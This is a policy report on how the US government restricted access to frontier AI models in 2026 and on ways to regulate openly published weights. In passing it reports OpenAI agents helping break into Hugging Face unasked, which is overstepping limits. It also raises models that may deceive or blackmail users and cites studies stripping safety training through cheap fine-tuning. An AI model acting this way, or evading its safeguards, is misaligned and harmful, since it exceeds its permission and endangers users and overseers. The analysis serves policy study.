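### OpenAI's releases and the unpublished framework

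OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models openly, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it limited them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government agreed to a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI had accepted the delay without receiving any directive and had described it as a short-term step.

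In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was dictating who could use the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays the report and says the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme, now needed government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true, since what happened to Fable 5 might lead a company to let officials approve its list.

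The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article based on Axios's reporting. On 4 August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta still hadn't seen the details, perhaps because the final version differed from the draft. The White House briefed companies later that day.

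In September both developers gave some customers more access than others to their newest releases. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). OpenAI restricted features within a single model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had given the highest cyber-risk rating in its own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model would go to selected organisations first, then within days to paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and OpenAI plans to loosen the safeguards for more customers through Daybreak.

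OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the company had submitted Astra for government review and called the process productive. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither side has to publish the results of such a review or disclose that one took place.

Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The most recent public step came on 3 December, when officials and the six companies that signed the separate White House accord of September agreed on dates for several commitments (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and have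 minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones concerns who should get a model early.

### What decided who got access

The condition for using these models changed several times in six months:

| Release | Who could use it | What access depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | The importance of the organisation's software, and its security |
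| Fable 5, 9 June | The general public | The model's safeguards |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | In practice nobody, although the directive barred only foreigners | Nationality |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | More than 100 organisations | A place on a list that Commerce had approved |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | A small group of partners known to the government | Identity, at officials' request |
| Fable 5, 1 July | The general public | Improved safeguards and official approval |
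| GPT-6 Astra, September | The general public, with a small group of testers for the full cyber abilities | Safeguards for the public, and identity and purpose for the testers |

A user's purpose matters most in principle, but a developer can rarely tell it from a request. A security engineer and a thief may use the same words to ask a model to find flaws in code. The alleged Fable 5 jailbreak shows the problem, since defenders ask models to find and fix flaws every day.

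Developers therefore use identity as a substitute. A company that maintains hospital software has a good reason to look for flaws in it and a lot to lose if it misuses the model. But approving the company doesn't vet each of its employees. It also doesn't help if the model does something nobody asked for, as the OpenAI agents did when they helped break into Hugging Face.

Nationality is a worse substitute. The directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a British hospital. It might have made sense as a brief emergency measure against foreign spies, but a spy could borrow an American's account.

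Safeguards are the only condition that concerns the model itself, and a developer can improve them and ask for another test. Fable 5 is unusual because the government tied access to a safety property of a finished model, though the government hasn't published the level of protection it requires. Testing before release, even with government testers involved, didn't protect the developer from a ban three days later.

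### Querying a model and holding its weights

Fable 5 customers get answers from a server but never hold the weights. The 2025 control on closed weights did not cover such answers, but the June directive did. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

The government's case is reasonable for a foreign engineer at Anthropic who can open the weights, since that person could copy the model or learn how it works. The case is much weaker for a customer in Toronto who gets a summary of a contract, which contains almost nothing about how to build Fable 5. Officials could argue that an answer containing working attack code is itself sensitive technology, but this would justify controlling only that kind of answer.

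BIS has a better argument when it regulates rented chips in foreign data centres, because those chips left the United States. Fable 5 hasn't left if it runs on an American server. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the directive as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover the use of a model. Legion's lawsuit could let a court decide the question, although the government may seek dismissal now that access is back.

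The restrictions work because Anthropic hosts the models. It could switch Fable 5 off on the evening the letter arrived, and could later restore Mythos 5 for only some organisations. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop attacks. It could have done none of this if it had handed out the weights, and nobody can recall published weights. But even with a hosted model, a customer who has found a flaw in a bank's software still knows about it after losing access.

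### Time to repair software

Restricted release gives defenders a head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly with no safeguards against misuse. Attackers can't use the flaws that Glasswing partners repair before then. About 50 partners found the 10,000 serious flaws in eight weeks, or roughly 25 per partner per week.

But finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs them, and Anthropic says checking, reporting and repairing them is now the slow part. The announcement doesn't include the number of the 10,000 flaws that the partners had fixed. Attackers may also learn about a flaw from the published repair and exploit that flaw against people who haven't installed the update. The number of repairs installed would be much better evidence that the programme works than the number of flaws found.

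The programme also reaches few defenders directly. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, 200 partners are one in a thousand. The partners' work also protects the many others who use their software, but a small water company with old custom software still has to wait. The executive order does direct agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

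Government review uses up some of the head start. If rivals are six to 12 months behind, a full 30-day review takes between a twelfth and a sixth of that time, and the partners can't start work until it ends. A quick review, or one that overlaps with the developer's own testing, would use up much less of it.

### Secrecy and favouritism

Criticism of the regime focuses on how officials make their decisions. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. In its article, also by Conner, it objects that the president has in effect created a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. Conner argues that under secret rules, officials could give one political party a new model before an election and withhold it from the other, or delay one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.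 These examples are hypothetical, but the public would have no obvious way to find out if they happened.

Anthropic's relations with the government make such suspicions more plausible. Earlier in 2026 the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. The dispute doesn't show that the June directive was retaliation, and the government lifted the directive within weeks. But officials can't easily prove that they would have treated another company the same way if they publish neither their evidence nor their criteria.

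Large developers also have an advantage when they know the rules and others don't. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely missing from the White House preview. A small company may have to decide whether to submit its model without knowing what the reviewers want. Customers abroad may turn to Chinese models if an American one can suddenly become unavailable. Stratfor (2026) warns in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* that the restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models.

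Some secrecy is justified. A detailed hacking benchmark could show foreign governments which attacks the NSA considers hardest to stop, and developers who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to the criteria for trusted partners, which are also secret. An official could say publicly that a partner must run critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software, and must protect its accounts to a certain standard, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

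The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar division. The US standards agency would publish criteria for partners based on what they do, while the benchmark could stay classified. Because the NSA currently both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, the paper also proposes outside assessment by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

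Published criteria would help companies seeking early access, but a company whose model the government withdraws needs other protections. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Conner wants Congress to make any such power temporary and to require disclosure and access to the courts. Under those terms, the Commerce Department could still have acted against Fable 5 on a Friday evening, but it would have had to explain why, and a judge could have reviewed the explanation.

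## Openly published weights: licence terms, gated downloads and rules on use

A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up the power that Anthropic used to switch off Fable 5. Anyone who downloads the file can keep, copy, alter and share it, often without the developer knowing who they are. Deleting the file from the developer's website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

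According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), more people can use an open-weight model than a closed one, and they can customise it more deeply and run it on their own machines, but the developer can't watch what they do. Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patient records to an outside company, and let a small team adapt one to a language that commercial developers neglect.

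Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on new examples, called fine-tuning, can undo this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of compute. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident when fine-tuning it, sometimes without standard tests detecting the change.

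Publishing weights doesn't make a model open source. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers who release weights keep the training code and data private. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) prefer the term "open spectrum AI" because openness comes in degrees. However, the download is the important step for anyone who wants to control a model.

Supporters and opponents of limits on publication agree that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Supporters conclude that any check must come before release. Opponents conclude that limits are hopeless, since one release anywhere in the world is enough to defeat them, and that governments should instead regulate what people do with models.

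### Licences that forbid certain uses

The mildest way to put a condition on published weights is to write it into the licence. A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) typically lets people download and modify a model but forbids some uses, such as harassment or spreading malware. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids similar uses and also bars military applications.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that generates these licences. Every licence contains ten compulsory clauses, and users can add up to 15 more. Users created 308 licences in 14 months. Clauses against deception, lawbreaking and malware were the most common, and clauses against uses that could injure or kill people were the least common. McDuff and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing a death. If so,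 custom licences may be weakest on the harms that worry governments most.

McDuff and colleagues also counted the licences on Hugging Face. Of 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 had a licence. They report that 12.1% had RAIL-type licences and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of all 1.7 million would be more than 650,000. About 79,000 models therefore had restrictions on use, just under 5% of all models on the site.

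The trend in restricted licences is unclear. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) called the adoption of RAIL licences considerable and growing, and McDuff and colleagues say it found their share rising from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. A later study's figure of 12.1% hardly suggests that restricted licences are becoming dominant, though the two studies may have counted differently. Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models have licences without behavioural use clauses, so a user who dislikes Llama's terms can choose another model.

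Many open-source developers object to licences that restrict use, because they think free software should include the freedom to run it for any purpose. But PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers open models whose licences rule out unethical uses.

### How well the restrictions hold

The Japan Times (2024) carried a Reuters report on the best-known apparent breach. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a military tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They had built it on Llama 2 13B, one of Meta's smaller models. Two of their three institutions were under the Chinese army's leading research body.

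Voice of Nigeria's *Chinese Researchers Develop Military AI Model Using Meta’s Llama* reports that Meta's director of public policy called the Chinese army's use of Meta's models "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and adds that Meta has limited means of enforcing the policy. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2025) also describes enforcement as a challenge. Meta could sue the Chinese state institutions involved, but winning wouldn't delete the model from their computers. The case is better evidence about licences than about military power, because a small model from 2023 is weak by current standards.

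Restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) audited software projects on GitHub that use a model. Only 0.4% of these projects kept the obligations of licences written for machine learning, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences, an older kind that requires modified versions to stay under the same terms.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar drift towards looser licences in families of adapted models. The first model may have a restrictive Llama, Gemma or OpenRAIL licence, while later models adapted from it have licences that permit almost any use. Someone who downloads the newest model may never see the original restrictions.

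A project can omit a restriction from its licence and still comply with it. For example, a recipe app that leaves out Llama's ban on military use is still not being used for military purposes. The audit shows that restrictions are often lost when models are reused, but nobody seems to know how many people do what a licence forbids. McDuff and colleagues say the tools for finding out are "severely lacking". Software can detect that a project contains a restricted model, but it has much more trouble detecting what the project does with it.

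A hosting platform can sometimes enforce a licence when the developer can't. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a model that apparently let users make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing whatever they wanted. Employees decided that people were using it for political purposes, which a custom licence on one of its components prohibited. The takedown enforced the licence, but against a use that many people would regard as harmless satire, and it removed only the copy on Hugging Face.

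*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) treats these licences as tools for setting norms rather than binding contracts, which seems about right. A large company has lawyers who read licences and a reputation to protect, so a ban on a particular use may well change its plans. Tech Policy Press points out that licence terms are meaningless to hostile states and scammers who already operate outside the law.

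### Regulating use and leaving publication free

A proposal in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, would regulate how people use AI models and let developers publish them freely. It sorts uses into tiers, each with its own duties. Such a scheme could require a chatbot company to tell people they are talking to software, require an employer who ranks job applicants to assess the risks and keep a human in charge, and restrict the most hazardous functions to vetted operators. The same model could fall into any of the three tiers, depending on who used it and for what.

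Enforcement under the proposal relies on companies that a model's users need in order to reach the public or make money. An app store can refuse to list a product, a cloud provider can close an account, and a payment firm can stop handling sales, all without controlling the model's weights. These companies give a regulator good leverage over a business that sells AI to thousands of customers, but almost none over somebody who uses a model at home and sells nothing.

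Writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) makes a similar case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how people make hammers. Laws against fraud and discrimination already apply when people use AI to break them, so Perault argues that governments should fund their enforcement, for instance by training prosecutors. Perault says rules on building models would mainly hurt start-ups, which can't afford dozens of lawyers.

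Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, so it stands to gain if they face fewer rules. The argument may still be right, but the hammer is an example that favours it. Governments regulate how companies make medicines, aircraft and explosives, because buyers can't easily check whether they are safe and a mistake can kill many people at once. How well the argument applies to a particular model depends on whether the model is more like a hammer or a medicine.

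Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that a model's creator can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, any more than the developer of a word processor can. If the law made creators liable for misuse, he said, only big businesses with large legal teams could release general-purpose tools. He recommended rules for high-risk areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

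American states already tend to regulate how AI is used. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed state AI bills and found that most of the activity does not regulate how developers build systems. In *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, the R Street Institute says Colorado was the first state to pass a law on "algorithmic discrimination", SB 205, and complains that this law and its imitators require compliance work before anyone has done any harm. Rules on use can therefore apply before harm occurs, and they can be burdensome.

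### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

The IEEE Spectrum proposal also appeals to free speech, an argument that depends heavily on American law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. If publishing weights is also speech, a law requiring developers to get permission first would be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow.

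It is harder to argue that weights are speech than that source code is. Nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code to learn how it works, although researchers do study weights to understand models. Courts also let governments regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's function.

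A general licensing system for open weights would therefore be vulnerable in court. A ban on publishing a particular model would have a better chance of surviving if tests showed that the model helped people make pathogens, because the government could point to a specific danger and a narrow remedy. Most rules on use avoid the problem because they regulate conduct, such as ranking job applicants or approving loans, rather than speech. Some don't, such as a rule on what a chatbot may tell voters.

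The argument is weaker outside the United States, and the EU's AI Act already covers published weights, though it partly exempts those released under open licences.

### People nobody can find and harm nobody can repair

Authorities can enforce a rule on use only if they can identify the user. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that after release, the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them are the main parties still able to check customers and monitor use. Researchers have developed ways to watermark weights or trace a modified copy to its original model. People can defeat both with some effort, but they make anonymous misuse harder.

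Opponents of limits on publication often say that a ban would stop only law-abiding people, because bad actors would download the model anyway. Tech Policy Press replies that bad actors still have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on rented servers. This is a good reply for the largest models, which few people can run at home, but a weaker one for a small model that fits on a laptop and that people can share on a memory stick.

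Supporters of bans on models and supporters of rules on use disagree less about enforcement than they appear to. If platforms and cloud companies can enforce rules on use, they can also help keep a banned model out of circulation, and a determined person who can avoid those companies can evade both kinds of rule. The argument that bans are futile is therefore a poor reason to prefer rules on use, at least when the concern is a skilled criminal working alone.

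Timing matters more, because most rules on use rely on punishment or compensation after the harm. This works for a wrongly rejected loan, where the bank can pay the customer, but not for an epidemic. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter a terrorist. It also gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would exceed its assets, because a company with $1 million can lose at most $1 million in court, whether it caused $1 million of damage or $1 billion.

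Defenders of open weights can reply that a model is only one of the things an attacker needs. Özcan and colleagues compared two expert reports on biological misuse, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. The reports differed on how urgent the danger was, but agreed that AI systems of the time couldn't fully automate creating a biological threat and that an attacker would still need considerable expertise. A government can therefore also monitor laboratories and materials. But that assessment dates from 2025 or earlier, and it becomes less reassuring as models improve.

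### Who is able to test a model

Users are also badly placed to find some faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a model tends to deceive people, the tendency will probably have developed during training, and that users will generally have little ability to detect it. It makes little sense to rely on rules for users when the system may blackmail or defraud them.

Open weights make this problem slightly smaller, because outside experts can examine the model and share what they find. But they can do so only once they have the weights, and by then other people may have them too. Before publication, only the developer can run tests or let others run them.

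Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, opposes certifying models before release because a certifier can't foresee which tools people will connect to a model or the settings in which they will use it. This is a serious weakness of early testing, since a model that can only write text may become much more dangerous when somebody gives it access to a bank account. But some dangers, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen, are already in the weights at release.

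dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* offers a sensible way to divide the work. The developer controls training, testing and release, so it should answer for those choices. Whoever builds the model into a product decides what data and tools it gets and whether a person must approve its actions, so that company should answer for those. The principle works well when both are honest businesses. It doesn't help with a downstream user who wants to cause harm.

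### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the first problem with rules on use is how they define a use. The Texas bill HB 1709 covered AI decisions with a material effect on access to a job. They argue that a small business might have had to write an impact assessment just for advertising a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Asking a chatbot to help draft the job description might have counted too. Rules this broad could discourage firms from trying AI, and would do nothing about a model that deceives its users.

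Some writers compare AI companies with banks rather than drug makers. A medicine usually doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. But regulators supervise the whole bank, because a safe financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank behind it fails. Frontier AI is more like banking because developers constantly change their systems and have to defend them against new attacks.

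Under their approach, a large developer might have to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found and how it had tested for them. It might also have to disclose any major decision that carried a substantial risk of severe harm, without first deciding whether it was releasing a "new model". Publishing the weights of a very capable system would presumably be such a decision. If a company tried to avoid the rules by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries, courts could treat the whole group as one firm, as they already do in other areas of law.

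The comparison with a bank fits a hosted model better than a published one. A regulator can make a developer fix a model that runs on the developer's servers, but once the weights are published, the developer may be unable to fix the copies other people have downloaded. Entity-based rules can affect the decision to publish and the testing and security that precede it, but not the people who download the weights. They also don't cover developers who spend less than the threshold, and they may be unenforceable against foreign developers.

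Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could become a serious gap. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating a handful of big companies would not be enough. They say they have no very good answer. Strict rules on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They recommend heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly by using frontier AI for defence.

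### Three proposals for open models

Gomes, Özcan and colleagues, and MAIAM each propose a different answer to this problem. All three support their solutions with argument, and none reports its own experiments. MAIAM has the most direct evidence for the problem it describes, because it cites tests in which researchers removed safeguards from open models.

Gomes argues that restricting open weights could make the world less safe. Without a supervised alternative, people would turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unauthorised tools, where nobody could audit what they did. Poorer countries would also depend more on foreign companies. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs, so many governments can't train their own models and need open models they can adapt.

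The paper's figures are mostly about other kinds of restriction. One smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people get round bans, which makes Gomes's prediction plausible. They don't show how many people would do so if developers stopped publishing their most capable models, or whether those people would cause more harm than the ones who gave up would have caused.

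Gomes adds that keeping weights private doesn't prevent fine-tuning attacks. Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But MAIAM points out that a company that hosts the model can detect such an attack and cut off the customer.

Gomes wants to put safeguards into chips instead of restricting weights. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs, report regularly to an authority, and tie each running copy of the most capable models to approved hardware. Gomes admits that chips already in use would stay outside the system for years. A more serious problem is that nobody could freely copy a model that runs only on approved hardware, so although Gomes defends openness, the proposal would make frontier models much less open than downloadable ones.

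Özcan and colleagues would keep most models open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, the developer would let only verified researchers download it. They take the idea from biomedical archives such as UK Biobank, which vets applicants and requires them to protect the data they receive. Other users could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the raw weights.

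Özcan and colleagues compare two releases from 2025 to argue that common standards are necessary. Anthropic did not publish the weights of Claude Opus 4 and warned that the model might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure the risks Anthropic warned about. The comparison therefore shows that companies set their own rules, but not that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4.

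Unlike sandboxes, verified downloads give every approved researcher a complete copy of the weights, which any of them could leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a copy appeared on a public forum about a week later. Stricter checks might delay a leak, and marking each copy might reveal who leaked it. But if 1,000 researchers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Even careful verification may therefore not be enough for a model whose leak would be disastrous.

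MAIAM would have an independent body sort AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning would be open to everyone. Systems for research and development would come with identity checks and usage terms that tighten as capability rises. Frontier systems would stay on controlled servers for vetted organisations. The body would rate each system from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of errors or misuse in its field (D), and its purpose and proven safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

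T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A small model for designing proteins might score 1 for autonomy and 2 for capability but 3 for its field. Because the highest score sets the tier, it would be a tier 3 system, and its developer could not publish the weights. This rule stops a developer from offsetting a serious danger with low scores elsewhere, but one overcautious score can also keep a useful model closed.

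MAIAM's most useful idea is to test whether safeguards survive deliberate fine-tuning. An ordinary safety test measures how the original model behaves, which is weak evidence of how a copy will behave after somebody has altered it for $200. Under MAIAM, a system with removable safeguards would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence.

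Evaluators have to assume a particular attacker for such a test, because a model that withstands $1,000 of fine-tuning may not withstand $100,000. Özcan and colleagues describe several methods that might make safeguards harder to remove, such as unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from the model, but they say these methods are at an early stage. If evaluators can remove nearly every safeguard cheaply, the test in effect measures what the model can do without safeguards, which is still the right thing to measure before publishing weights.

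MAIAM illustrates its argument with curves showing how access should narrow as capability rises, but the curves contain no measurements. It acknowledges that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so it predicts that tiers will make the spread of frontier models slower and rarer but won't end it.

### A biased hiring tool and help with a biological weapon

The case for each kind of rule depends on the harm. The two examples below both start with a model that anyone can download:

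| Rule | Biased hiring tool | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Licence term | May influence an employer with a reputation to protect | An attacker ignores it |
| Rule on use | Applies to an employer whom applicants and regulators can identify | Usually applies too late, to a person who is hiding |
| Test before release | Can find some bias, but not bias that the employer's own data adds | Can find dangerous abilities before copies spread |

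Suppose an employer downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on records of past hires and uses it to rank 500 male and 500 female applicants. The tool shortlists 100 of the men and 50 of the women. If the two groups are equally qualified, the tool is unfairly favouring men. This bias may come entirely from the employer's records, in which case no test of the original model could have found it. A licence that forbids discrimination adds little to existing law, and the model's developer may never hear about the case.

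The employer can compare the shortlisting rates, correct the tool and reconsider the women it rejected. A regulator can demand the figures, and a court can award compensation. Rules on use therefore work best here, as long as they cover the ranking of applicants rather than every algorithm involved in a job advertisement, which is what Ball and Ramakrishnan fear. Making the developer get permission to publish the model would burden thousands of harmless users and probably wouldn't have helped the women.

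If the same model can guide an amateur through the difficult steps of growing a pathogen, a new rule on use would add little, because laws against biological weapons already exist. The attacker can also run the model offline, where no platform can monitor the questions. The last good opportunity to deal with the model itself is before publication, when the developer or a government laboratory can remove its safeguards and test how much it helps an amateur.

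Such a test would miss some dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a capable agent that knows nothing about making pathogens, and a weaker model that does. Each might pass on its own, but an attacker who had both could combine them. Testers could try likely combinations of existing models, but not combinations with models that don't exist yet.

Regulators would also have to decide what to do with the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting involved in biological threats before publishing the model in August 2025. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well.

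A developer with this result can argue that publishing its model adds little risk, since an attacker could already download a similar one. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but every developer can use it in turn. If each new model is only slightly more helpful to attackers than the last, no single release looks dangerous, even though together they may give amateurs abilities that no regulator would have approved in one step. A fixed limit on how much help a published model may give would prevent this, but it would sometimes make a developer hold back a model that is hardly more dangerous than one already on the internet.
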